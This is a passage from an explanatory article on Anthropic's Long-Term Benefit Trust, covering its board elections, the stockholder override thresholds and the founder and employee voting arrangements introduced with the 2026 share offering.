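The Trust had the right to elect a majority of the board from November 2024, but Anthropic did not report an actual majority until 14 April 2026, when it announced Narasimhan's appointment and wrote that "Trust-appointed directors now make up a majority of the Board". That was about seventeen months after the Trust could have had a majority, but more than a year before the deadline in the certificate. Most of the confusion about the Trust's control comes from not distinguishing the right to elect a majority from having one in office. Some accounts describe the Trust as controlling the board since 2024, and others as still waiting to do so in late 2026. Kahn wrote in October 2026 that the Trust would "eventually" elect a majority, and Kingston found it strange that Anthropic itself still linked to a description of the majority in the future tense.

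By then the board had grown from five seats to seven, so a majority meant four directors instead of three. Three of the four are clear. In January 2026 Anthropic quoted Shah crediting the Trust with appointing Kreps and Hastings, and the April statement added Narasimhan. The fourth is less certain. Liddell had joined on 13 February, but the announcement did not mention the Trust. Kingston at first took the April statement to mean that the Trust had chosen Liddell after all, but after a suggestion from Stein-Perlman he decided that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei.

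The earlier, five-seat board may explain how a founder could be counted among the Trust's directors. Under the 2024 certificate, ordinary stockholders would elect one director, investors with preferred stock another, and the Trust the remaining three. But after Hastings joined, the five directors were the two Amodeis, Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital, Kreps and Hastings. With all five seats taken, the Trust could elect a third director only by replacing a sitting one, presumably one of the Amodeis, or by formally electing one of the Amodeis itself. Enlarging the board avoided that problem. According to loops, by October 2026 ordinary stockholders elected two directors, the Amodeis, preferred stockholders elected Razavi, and the Trust elected four.

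On that division of seats, Liddell must be one of the Trust's directors, because no other seat is left for him. This is the better reading, though it too was reached by elimination, and it describes the board in October rather than in April. Both readings give the same totals. The Trust had four of seven directors from 14 April until 22 May 2026, when Kreps stepped down, and three of six afterwards. The majority that Anthropic had promised in 2023 therefore lasted a little over five weeks. The trustees had still not filled Kreps's seat when the company filed for its public offering on 26 October, five months later.

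Expanding the board to seven seats let the Trust appoint a majority without pushing out a founder, which must have made the change easier for everyone to accept. But it also meant the trustees had to find four suitable people, and they had taken until May 2025 to find two.

### What the trustees are known to have done

Electing directors is the best documented part of the trustees' work. They are not publicly known to have removed a director. Kreps announced his own resignation, which loops presumed was due to a conflict of interest. The threat of removal could still have influenced directors, but outsiders can't observe that.

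Anthropic says the trustees also advise its board and leaders on critical decisions, especially those involving AI's risks and effects on society. It also expected Bernanke to contribute to its economic research. The announcements of new trustees include no examples of past advice or information about how often the trustees meet. Advising gives the trustees regular contact with the company and a chance to notice problems early. But it also means they partly help the managers they are supposed to check, and they may find it harder to object to a plan they helped shape.

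The reports that the trustees receive before a model's release probably matter more than their formal right to request information, because they don't have to ask for the reports. But the reports contain the conclusions of Anthropic's own staff, and a trustee without technical help would find it hard to spot what the staff had missed.

The most specific report of the trustees' advice concerns Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic restricted to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The *Financial Times* reported in September that the trustees had encouraged a limited release. If so, they were doing roughly what Anthropic had said the Trust was for, in a case where a general release would have been commercially tempting. But Anthropic's executives had strong reasons of their own to be careful with a model that could break into computer systems. The episode would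 be better evidence of the trustees' influence if the executives had wanted a wide release and then changed their minds.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures fell behind. The board was required to consult the Trust first, but no public record shows what the trustees said. They may have agreed that a pause by one company would achieve little while its competitors carried on, or they may have objected and been overruled. The change came about two months before Anthropic reported a Trust-elected majority on the board, so the trustees could not have counted on the directors they had elected to block it. They also had little time to act as a group, because Bahl and Robinson had left and Cuéllar had joined only the month before.

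Trustees who disagreed strongly could have resigned and explained why, but none is known to have done so. When Robinson left in January, he said he was impressed by how far the commitment of Anthropic's leaders and trustees to safety had "endured". His view carries some weight because he had seen the company from the inside for more than two years, but he gave it in the company's own announcement, a month before the policy changed.

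### Slow appointments and the backstop defence

Critics say the delays suggest that the trustees do not treat the job as urgent. They argue that if AI may be as dangerous as Anthropic says, overseeing the company should be some trustees' main job, but most have had demanding jobs elsewhere. Some have suggested that the trustees hire full-time staff who do not answer to Anthropic, or that a safety researcher at the company report directly to the trustees. Kingston quoted Stein-Perlman's worry that the Trust had lost its AI safety experts without replacing them and was electing directors from outside the field. Kingston thought that by 2026 the trustees had strong expertise in foreign policy and economic disruption but less in the risk of losing control of AI systems.

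Defenders of the Trust point out that the dates in the certificate are the earliest on which the trustees could elect directors, and that nothing required them to do so at once. They argue that a bad director can do more harm than a vacant seat, and that good candidates may need months to sell shares in a competitor or leave another post. They also see the Trust as a safeguard in case the company's leaders or owners abandon its mission, so they consider the number of seats filled while the company is keeping to that mission a poor measure of the Trust's value. On this view, trustees who are content with how the company is run have no reason to hurry, and could act quickly if that changed.

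The argument about careful searches is convincing for a delay of a few months but less so for one of seventeen, especially as the trustees had eight months' warning from the $6 billion trigger. Some of that delay may have come from the lack of a vacant seat on the five-seat board, but the trustees had the right to ask for one.

The backstop argument is stronger, because the Trust keeps its legal power even when a seat is empty. But the Trust has to be ready before an emergency. Newly elected directors need time to understand the company, and the trustees need to know which of them would stand up to a popular chief executive. If the Trust has only two or three members, a single illness or resignation could also leave it unable to act convincingly when it most needs to.

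The empty seat had a more immediate effect, because a board of six can split three to three, and loops reports that the chief executive normally breaks a tie. While the trustees left Kreps's seat vacant, Dario Amodei could pass most proposals with the support of the other two stockholder-elected directors, Daniela Amodei and Razavi, even if all the Trust's directors voted against him. He could not break a tie in which he had a conflict of interest, such as a vote on his own dismissal. But a tied motion ordinarily fails, so the Trust's directors would still have needed Daniela Amodei or Razavi to vote with them to remove him.

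## When can stockholders override the trustees, and why did Anthropic allow it?

Trustees elect their own successors, so stockholders who object to how the trustees use their powers cannot vote them out in the usual way. But if enough stockholders agree, they can change the Trust's terms or end it. Some critics suspect this leaves the Trust powerless, while the Harvard paper that Fortune covered argues that it makes the Trust workable. Which view is right depends largely on how many stockholders have to agree, and which ones.

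### Three ways to change the Trust

In 2023, Morley and colleagues described three routes for any amendment that could materially alter the Trust or its rights:

- The trustees and the stockholders agree to it.
- The trustees and the directors agree to it. This route closes once the trustees have the power to elect a majority of the board.
- A supermajority of stockholders agrees to it, with or without the trustees.

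The same rules apply to the trust agreement, the certificate of incorporation and the main contracts between the Trust and the company. If the rules differed, anyone who wanted to weaken the Trust could target whichever document was easiest to change.

Anthropic expected to make most changes with the trustees' agreement. The route through the directors was probably the most convenient, because a board meeting is quicker to arrange than a stockholder vote. The lawyers didn't explain why that route stops being available, but the likely reason is that trustees who choose most of the directors would be negotiating largely with their own appointees. The trustees could then lengthen their terms or widen their powers without asking anyone else.

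Going by the dates in the certificate, material changes could be made through the directors until November 2024 and have needed the stockholders' support since then. Anthropic's fundraising sped up the phase-in and so shortened the period when the company could most easily adjust its experiment.

### Why Anthropic wanted a failsafe

Anthropic described the override as its answer to one of the hardest design problems. The Trust had to withstand "end runs while the stakes are high", when people have the most to gain by getting around it. But Anthropic also thought that such a structure is rarely right on the first try, and nobody could fix its mistakes if it couldn't be changed.

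This is a good reason to allow amendments, but most amendments could still require the trustees' consent. An override is needed when the trustees are the problem, for example if they stop doing the job or come under the influence of a competitor. The trustees choose their own successors, so the problem could last for years. The directors would be poorly placed to solve it, since most would owe their seats to the trustees. A court can make trustees follow the terms of a trust, but that doesn't help if the terms are flawed.

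That left the stockholders, whose financial interests the Trust was meant to counterbalance. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers mentioned any requirement that stockholders show the Trust has failed, so a large enough majority could apparently end it even if it was working as its designers intended.

A public official could have had the final say instead of the stockholders. OpenAI made an agreement with state attorneys general in October 2025, and Fortune quoted a prediction that OpenAI might ask them to modify the agreement if the company's structure got in the way of a stock market listing. Officials may give in to such a request, but they don't own shares in the company. Anthropic's Trust is not a charity, so no attorney general supervises it, and Anthropic would have had to persuade an official to take on this role.

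Anthropic's lawyers gave the override a second purpose, calling it "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees" and saying that it protects stockholders' interests. Anthropic had written about a design that might turn out to be wrong, whereas the lawyers wrote about trustees who might do something stockholders dislike. If the trustees elected directors who held back a profitable model because they thought it was dangerous, the Trust would be working by Anthropic's account, and stockholders would have no reason to override it. The lawyers' explanation suggests that the override could be meant for just this kind of case.

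Both accounts gave the same two reasons for raising the required supermajority over time. Experience would reduce the need for changes, and more powerful technology would make it more important that the company keep its commitment. The second reason is convincing whether or not the first holds. If AI becomes more dangerous, stockholders will probably also have more money at stake, so a supermajority requirement that was high enough in 2023 may no longer be high enough.

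### What the certificate required in 2024

In 2023, Anthropic said only that the supermajorities would be "sufficiently large". The figures became known in June 2024, when Stein-Perlman quoted the relevant clause in *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation*. To amend the parts of the certificate that protect the Trust, stockholders had to reach the "Transfer Approval Threshold", either by winning a large share of the total vote or by winning separate votes in three groups.

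| Route | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total vote | At least 75% | At least 85% |
| Separate votes, all three needed: | | |
| Founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |

Founders and employees of a startup usually hold common stock, while investors buy preferred stock, which gives them extra rights such as being paid first if the company is sold. Non-voting preferred stock and the Trust's own Class T stock don't count in either route. The separate votes also exclude common stock held by anyone other than the founders. The requirement for the Series A investors, who backed the company in 2021, became very slightly easier to meet in November 2025.

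Anthropic had written that the supermajorities would increase as the Trust's power phased in. In the certificate they increased only once, a year after the phase-in was complete, so the thresholds were still at their lower level during the first year in which the trustees could elect a majority of the board. The trustees didn't use their full power that year, which weakens a possible defense of the delay, that it let stockholders see how the trustees used that power before it became harder to take away. The certificate tied the increase to dates and fundraising rather than to experience with the Trust, which is harder to define.

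An amendment also needed the votes of at least 75% of the board. On a full board of five, that meant four directors, so if the Trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to support weakening it. On a full board of seven, it would take six directors, including at least three of the Trust's four. The trustees could also replace a director who seemed likely to vote to weaken the Trust. Stein-Perlman concluded that the Trust would have "tons of protection" from changes to the certificate once it had elected a majority of the board.

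The protection depended on the trustees filling their seats. Until Hastings joined in May 2025, Kreps was the only Trust-elected director on a board of four. If the 75% requirement counted sitting directors, the other three could have met it without him. They would still have needed the stockholders' votes, and the trustees could have filled the empty seat in response. But the slow appointments left the Trust more exposed than its designers had planned.

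Two clauses also puzzled Stein-Perlman because they seemed to make the Trust impossible to remove. One says that the Class T stock exists until the Trust decides to convert it, and the other says that Anthropic cannot take away the stockholder's powers while that stock exists. He called this reading "crazy" and assumed that he had misunderstood something, because the certificate elsewhere sets out how to amend those powers. Overall, he found nothing alarming and took that as slightly good news, though he wasn't a lawyer and warned that he would probably miss a well-hidden loophole.

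### Why the override is probably in the trust agreement

The board vote is a problem for Anthropic's description of the override, because stockholders cannot easily use an amendment to get around the trustees if three quarters of the directors have to approve it and the trustees choose most of the directors. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic's description would be "odd and misleading" if it referred to the certificate, and suggested it might refer to the trust agreement instead.

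In October 2026, loops came to a similar conclusion after reading the certificate, which Anthropic had amended the month before. The certificate had no provision letting other stockholders override the Trust. One clause allowed Anthropic to convert the Class T stock into ordinary common stock, which would end its special power over the board, but this required both the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. Since Anthropic had said that an override existed, loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement.

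Other evidence supports this. Morley and colleagues had listed the trust agreement among the documents that a supermajority of stockholders could amend. TIME, which reviewed the incorporation documents in 2024, described the override as a power to rewrite the rules that govern the Trust.

An override in the trust agreement could work without any change to the certificate. The certificate determines what the holder of the Class T stock can do, such as electing directors, while the trust agreement determines who the trustees are and how they must use that stock. Stockholders could amend the agreement so that someone else chose the trustees, or they could end the Trust altogether. Under the current Delaware statute, reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, any property left when a purpose trust ends goes where the trust's terms direct. That property would include the stock that elects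 most of Anthropic's board, and outsiders had not seen the clause that would determine who received it.

The *Financial Times* has reported that the override requires 85%. The 2024 certificate set the same figure for the total vote from November 2025, which suggests that the certificate and the trust agreement share the same thresholds, as the lawyers had said. The report doesn't establish whether the trust agreement also allows the separate votes by founders and investors. That matters because those votes can succeed with much less than 85% of the total.

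### An example with invented holdings

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares, not counting the Class T stock. The holdings below are invented and not an estimate of Anthropic's.

| Holder | Shares | Actual share of votes | Share of votes if every share had one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 250 | 35.7% | 25% |
| Employees | 140 | 20.0% | 14% |
| Series A investors | 50 | 7.1% | 5% |
| A venture fund that invested later | 110 | 15.7% | 11% |
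| Other later investors | 150 | 21.4% | 15% |
| Two technology companies, 150 non-voting shares each | 300 | 0% | 30% |

Only 700 of the shares carry votes, so an override needs 595 votes (85%), and any holder or group with more than 105 can block it. The venture fund can do this alone, because the other holders have only 590 votes. The founders, the employees and the other later investors are each a large enough group to block an override if its members vote together. The Series A investors are not, because the other holders have 650 votes. The certificate measured the percentage against all outstanding votes, so not voting would have the same effect as voting against.

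If the technology companies' shares also carried votes, an override would need 850 of 1,000 votes, and blocking one would take more than 150. The venture fund could no longer block an override alone. Each technology company would be one share short of doing so, but together they could block any override. Making their shares non-voting therefore prevents them from either helping to override the trustees or protecting them, and it gives every other holder more influence.

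In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust Is Powerless*, Stein-Perlman worried that a few large holders, perhaps Amazon and Google, could make a supermajority easy to reach. Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in May 2024 that neither company owned voting shares, so their votes would not count towards a supermajority. He said the same of the Series B stock, much of which the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX had originally bought. A person familiar with the matter told TIME that Amazon and Google each owned less than 15% of Anthropic, so even with full voting rights they would have held less than 30% between them, well short of 75%. A broad agreement among founders and investors was a more realistic way to reach the threshold.

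The separate votes make such an agreement easier. In the example, the rules in force from November 2025 would require 408 votes, or 58% of the total: 188 of the founders' 250, 25 of the Series A investors' 50, and 195 of the 260 held by the fund and the other later investors. The employees could block the 85% route but would have no say in this one. Under the earlier rules, bare majorities of the three groups would have been enough. Those add up to 283 votes, or about 40%, so the founders and investors could have met the stockholder requirement even with most of the company's votes against them.

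The increase in November 2025 still made a difference, because it allowed the venture fund in the example to block both routes by itself, when previously it could block neither. But 85% fairly describes the barrier only when the founders oppose the change. When most of them support it, the barrier may be much lower.

A company can also change the balance by issuing shares. According to loops, a simple majority of Anthropic's board could issue more of the stock that the certificate already authorised, although some kinds of issue would trigger protections for existing investors. If the company in the example issued 50 new voting shares to an investor who favoured an override, the venture fund's 110 votes would fall to 14.7% of the total, and the fund could no longer block an override on its own. Directors elected by the Trust could vote against such an issue, which gives the trustees another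 reason to keep those board seats filled.

Stein-Perlman tried to work out the real holdings but concluded that he couldn't do so from public information. Only some Series C shares carried votes, and he couldn't tell which investors held them. He still tentatively concluded that the thresholds were reasonable. The calculation changed again when Anthropic, before its public offering, arranged for a company owned by its founders to hold 50.1% of the general vote.

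### The separate right to enforce the Trust

The company and its long-standing stockholders can also enforce the Trust, which means asking a court to make the trustees follow its terms. This differs from the override, which lets stockholders change those terms. Morley and colleagues did not specify how much equity stockholders must hold to enforce the Trust, or for how long. The minimum holding period presumably stops an investor from buying a block of shares and suing the trustees the next day.

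Stein-Perlman was unsure about this right. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, he wrote that it sounded like "a straightforward way for Anthropic/stockholders to subvert the Trust", and he expected it to matter more than the voting thresholds. Someone independent of the company later told him that it was a normal feature of Delaware law and relevant only if the trustees broke the rules. He welcomed this explanation but had not verified it.

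The statute mostly supports the reassuring answer. The lawyers had cited section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code. The 2020 version of that section gives the person who enforces a purpose trust no general power to rewrite it.

Delaware has since rewritten the section to bring its law into line with modern purpose trust statutes elsewhere, according to a bill summary on the legislation tracker Plural Policy. In the new version, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a person with the right to enforce such a trust is an "enforcer". Unless the trust's terms provide otherwise, an enforcer is a fiduciary, which roughly means they have a legal duty to put the trust's purposes ahead of their own. A stockholder who used the position only to raise profits might breach that duty. By default, people with only a "general public interest" in the trust's purpose also can't ask the court to appoint or remove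 an enforcer. If Anthropic and its stockholders failed to act against bad trustees, a member of the public therefore probably couldn't ask the court for a better enforcer.

The new version does let each enforcer veto some amendments, but an enforcer cannot make them alone. Some changes to a purpose trust that has no beneficiaries can be made outside court, and by default every enforcer must consent to these in writing or at least not object. The effect on Anthropic may be small, since a trust's own terms can replace the default, and the Trust has detailed amendment rules of its own.

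Stein-Perlman's suspicion has some basis, though, because the Trust's purpose includes the financial interests of stockholders. A group of long-standing investors with far less than 85% of the vote could argue in court that the trustees had neglected those interests by choosing directors who cared too little about profit. The trustees would have a good defence, since their task is to ensure that the company balances several aims, and a court would probably be reluctant to do the balancing for them. But a lawsuit takes time and money even if the trustees win, and part-time trustees might prefer to elect directors who are unlikely to provoke one.

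## What did the 2026 share offering change in the terms and the explanation?

The stockholder override depends on who holds the votes, and Anthropic changed how they were distributed when it went public. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, by August 2026 the company was preparing to give its founders stock with extra votes, to help protect them from outside stockholders. Its leaders had never had extra votes before. Anthropic published the terms in the registration statement it filed on 26 October, and priced the shares at $83 each on 18 November. Financer's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) puts the sale at 980 million shares, with 23.65 million sold by the seven co-founders and the rest by the company.

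The Trust kept its power to elect a majority of the directors, but the balance between the trustees, founders and outside stockholders changed.

### Five classes of stock

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote while Class F exists | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
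| F | A company owned by the co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Trust (one share) | Elects and removes most of the directors, but has no general vote | No |

The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, warns against adding the Trust's and the founders' powers together as if they were percentages of the same vote. The Trust fills four of the seven board seats without needing any general votes. The founders, with 50.1% of the general vote, normally decide who fills the other three and whether proposals put to stockholders generally pass.

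Anthropic told buyers that holders of Class A stock "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Class N stock turns into Class A stock when its holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer. So if Amazon or Google sold shares, the new votes would dilute the other Class A holders but not the founders' 50.1%.

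### How the founders' share works

A company called the Founder LLC holds the Class F share. Its first members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of the founders who are still members decides how it votes, so a decision currently takes four of them.

If no majority of the founders can agree, their votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the founders' votes also go to it. These make up 29.94% and 30.06% of the total vote, so the proposal gets 60%. A deadlock among the founders therefore leaves the decision to the Class A holders, although the founders are themselves large Class A holders.

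The founders' control doesn't depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each holds about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still keep a say over the controlling vote. Issuing new stock doesn't dilute that vote.

It ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have been in the LLC for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave, whereas the Trust's power has no end date. Long before five founders had left, very few people could direct more than half of the general vote. If three founders were left, any two would be a majority, and those two could be the Amodei siblings.

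KSL reported that once the founders' share ended, the directors would divide into three groups of similar size, with one group elected each year for a three-year term. Companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer with most of the votes cannot replace the whole board at once. Most large American companies have since dropped it. While the Trust exists, outside stockholders could not elect a majority of Anthropic's board anyway, so the staggered terms would matter most if the Trust had also ended.

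Anthropic also planned for that possibility, saying it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no commitment to the mission came to hold the Class T stock, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This protection is modest because the law gives directors of a public benefit corporation wide discretion over how to balance its aims, and the new holder would choose most of the directors.

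### An employee vote on a trustees' choice

Anthropic wrote on the cover page of its October filing that the Trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove the company's directors. One exception involves the company's employees.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes the Class E stock that Anthropic created for its staff. Holders lose it if they go to work for a competitor, presumably so that a rival cannot gain influence over Anthropic's board by hiring people. The Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting describes how an employee vote can limit the trustees. It applies to one of the Trust's four seats and works in three steps:

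1. The trustees choose a candidate for the seat.
2. A board committee, presumably the nominating committee, can refuse to accept the choice and refer it to the employees.
3. The employees vote on the candidate.

The committee decides whether the employees get a vote, though it cannot veto the candidate on its own. Nasdaq rules normally call for independent directors to handle nominations, but they exempt "controlled companies", and KSL traces Anthropic's exemption to the Trust's power over the board. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. If that committee makes the referrals, a founder can legally help challenge the trustees' choice because of the trustees' own power over the board.

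This arrangement is probably why Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The allocation of seats partly supports his conclusion. The founders' votes fill three of the seven seats, and the trustees can fill another three without this check. If the committee and the employees reject a candidate for the remaining seat, the trustees have no majority until they find someone acceptable, and the board could split three to three. Before the offering, the chief executive broke most ties. If that rule survived, a rejection could leave the founders in control.

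But the reported procedure gives the founders no power to choose the seventh director themselves, so "overrule" is too strong if it means that they can. The trustees could keep proposing people, and once all four of their directors were in office, those four could outvote the other three. If the check covers only elections, the trustees could also remove a director they had accepted as a compromise and try again. The founders would have the advantage in a delay, because an empty seat would hurt the trustees more.

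The outcome also depends on how the employees vote. Many own shares, and all work for the managers whom the trustees are supposed to check. In 2023, OpenAI's staff backed their chief executive against the board by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees can now back theirs by vote, though only over a single seat. But people who joined the company because of its mission might side with the trustees, and a trustees' candidate who won such a vote would be in a stronger position than one the committee had let through.

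### Who can now change or end the Trust?

The offering made the trust agreement public. Rijo lists the trust and founder agreements among the 33 exhibits to the October filing. Four days earlier, the *Wall Street Journal* article that Bilanz published in German had described the Trust's terms as undisclosed. loops had called for Anthropic to publish the agreement immediately, and guessed that the offering might make it public.

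The filed agreement should specify how stockholders can amend or end the Trust. It is uncertain whether the agreement keeps the 85% threshold that the *Financial Times* reported in September, and whether the founders' 50.1% counts towards that threshold. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) says only that changing the structure would need substantial agreement from a variety of parties. The table uses the old thresholds as examples to show how much depends on the rule.

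| If an override needs | Could outside stockholders do it without the founders? | What would the founders need? |
|---|---|---|
| 85% of the general vote, including Class F | No, because they have at most 49.9% | About 70% of the Class A votes, including their own |
| 85% of the Class A votes alone | Only if the founders hold no more than 15% of those votes | 85% of the Class A votes, including their own |
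| Separate votes of the founders and other stockholders, as in 2024 | No | Support from most of the other stockholders |

Under the middle rule, it would be close whether the founders hold 15% of the Class A votes. They have 240 million shares each, or about 1.7 billion in total. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million Class N shares. These make up about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. The founders would therefore reach 15% only if about a third of all the stock were non-voting. The fund holds about 5% of the company and Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, so the result could depend on the size of Google's holding.

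The founders' Class A votes will also shrink as they give shares away, unless the recipients let them keep the votes. Dario Amodei already votes the shares of two charities under proxies that the charities cannot revoke.

The middle rule seems the least likely of the three. Anthropic gave the Class F share a majority on almost everything stockholders decide, and the 2024 certificate already gave the founders a separate vote on one route to changing the Trust's protections. Under either of the other rules, outside stockholders could not override the trustees without the founders. The first rule might allow an exception if the LLC deadlocked, because the founders' votes would then follow those of the Class A holders.

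If this is right, the offering gave the founders a veto over the override, so investors angry about a delayed model could no longer end the Trust by themselves. The founders could not end it by themselves either, since 50.1% is far short of 85%, but they would start with most of the votes they needed. They would also have an advantage in winning the rest, because stockholders unhappy with the trustees' caution would be obvious allies.

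The founders' majority in the general vote doesn't let them dismiss the Trust's directors or rewrite the certificate without the board, so the trust agreement is probably still easier to change.

### A different description of the Trust's job

In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic wrote that the Trust helped align the company's governance with its mission of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. It expected the trustees to matter most in extreme events. On the cover page of the 2026 filing, Anthropic describes the Trust's task as helping to ensure that the company "responsibly balances its goals as a public benefit corporation", and does not mention extreme events. Anthropic changed how it describes the Trust, but the company's own stated purpose is essentially the same as before.

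The 2023 and 2026 descriptions suggest different attitudes for a trustee. If everyone else in the company has reasons to favour profit, a trustee can do the most good by arguing the other side. A trustee whose task is to keep a balance has to give weight to profit too, and may decide that the company has become too cautious. Suppose the board is considering a three-month delay to investigate a small chance of a catastrophe. On the 2023 account, the trustees were there to make sure somebody took that chance seriously, whereas on the 2026 account they could reasonably ask whether the delay was worth its cost to stockholders.

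The idea of balancing predates the 2026 filing, though. In 2023, Morley and colleagues had already described the trustees' duty as combining profit with the mission. The filing is closer to this legal account than to the company's original announcement, and its wording follows Delaware's statute on public benefit corporations. Lawyers prefer such language in a prospectus because investors can sue over misleading statements, and a promise that the trustees would put humanity first would have been hard to reconcile with their actual duties.

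Anthropic also still described the Trust as a check. When it announced Bernanke's appointment in July 2026, it wrote that the trustees help the company to "responsibly maintain that balance" and also provide "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". The new wording is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic had changed its mind about the Trust, and better evidence that Anthropic had told the public about only half of the trustees' job in the original announcement.

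### What buyers learned about safety and profit

The filing's cover page described the directors' duty to balance stockholders' returns against other interests, so anyone who bought the shares had notice that the board might choose safety over profit. Lichtenberg quotes a warning elsewhere in the filing about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic added further text on AI safety when it amended the filing in early November, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

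Mowshowitz, who read the October filing closely, thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He thought the company wanted credit for a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. Companies usually have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors who were warned find it harder to sue. But a prospectus also has to sell shares, and buyers may not want to hear how much profit the company would give up.

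A more specific problem is Anthropic's business plan, whose core Mowshowitz summarises as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. He also reads the filing as ruling out any slowdown by Anthropic alone. He thinks Anthropic would accept outside evaluators inside the company, but would take further steps to control the pace of AI only if the rest of the industry did too.

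If the trustees came to think that self-improving AI was becoming too dangerous, directors who agreed would have to hold back work that Anthropic has told investors it needs to compete. The law would let them do so after an informed decision. But they would be acting against the company's published strategy, and a colleague who wanted to continue could cite the prospectus against them.

Stokel-Walker found no plain answer in the prospectus about who decides whether to release a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, told him that he had not seen an explicit requirement to defer to the board. Popular AI notes that Anthropic gave the trustees no authority over daily management or setting strategy. The board oversees the managers, so it can presumably step in, but it would have to know about the problem in time.

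OpenAI has a more explicit rule. Under its 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power. Paul Christiano, one of the Trust's first trustees, joined the foundation's board in September 2026. The foundation might not use this power well, however, because many of its directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

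### The case for the founders' vote

Without the Class F share, the offering could have left the Trust more exposed. Public stockholders would have elected the three directors whom the trustees don't choose and held many of the votes needed for an override. An investment fund that wanted faster releases could have bought shares, campaigned for those seats and urged other stockholders to weaken the Trust. Such a campaign is now unlikely to succeed unless it persuades the founders. Anthropic defended the founders' role by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Reuters reported the passage in September, and Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026) reproduced it.

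The existing stockholders also had a chance to refuse. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company had asked them to approve the new structure. Extra votes for founders are common. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, shares of newly public technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while shares of those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points.

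These returns don't prove that founders run companies better when nobody can outvote them. Investors may accept weak voting rights only from the companies they most want to own, and those companies might have done well anyway. The figures measure profit, so they also cannot show whether founder control makes a company safer.

The argument about outside pressure is a good reason to keep the deciding votes away from public investors, but a weaker reason to give them to the founders. Anthropic could have given the 50.1% to the Trust, or made any change to the Trust depend on the trustees' consent. One objection to both options is that they would have given even more power to a few part-time trustees who choose their own successors. Frazier had already called the Trust "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Dividing power between trustees and founders lets each group resist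 the other's mistakes, but two of the founders are also the company's top executives, whose decisions the trustees most need to check.

The founders' promise to donate 80% of their stock addresses part of this concern, because they would have less to gain from a risky launch. But each would still have about 48 million shares, worth about $4 billion at the offer price, so they would not be as disinterested as the trustees.

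The Class F share also gives no protection against outsiders who have contracts rather than votes. By November 2026 Anthropic had commitments of $895.4 billion for computing power. Broadcom, a chip company, had agreed to finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's equipment rent at 9% interest or more, and Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that both companies bought stock at the time of the offering and that another $10 billion in conditional financing from Google was still available to Anthropic afterwards. If Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons and its revenue fell, it would still owe the rent, and some of this financing could become harder to get.

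## Does the Trust bind Anthropic to its mission?

If the founders created the Trust to bind themselves, the test is whether it still binds Anthropic when the people who run or finance the company want something the trustees oppose. Commentators were discussing such conflicts before Anthropic announced the Trust, and within months they were debating a real one at OpenAI.

### Early reactions

Anthropic gave the journalist Dylan Matthews an early look at the Trust's design. His profile of the company, *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, appeared in Vox in July 2023, two months before Anthropic announced the Trust. Matthews found it remarkable that the founders were giving up control of their board, and described the hope that this would provide a kind of "kill switch" for dangerous AI. Fried and Reiter later used the same phrase for nearly the opposite, the stockholders'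 power to dismiss the trustees.

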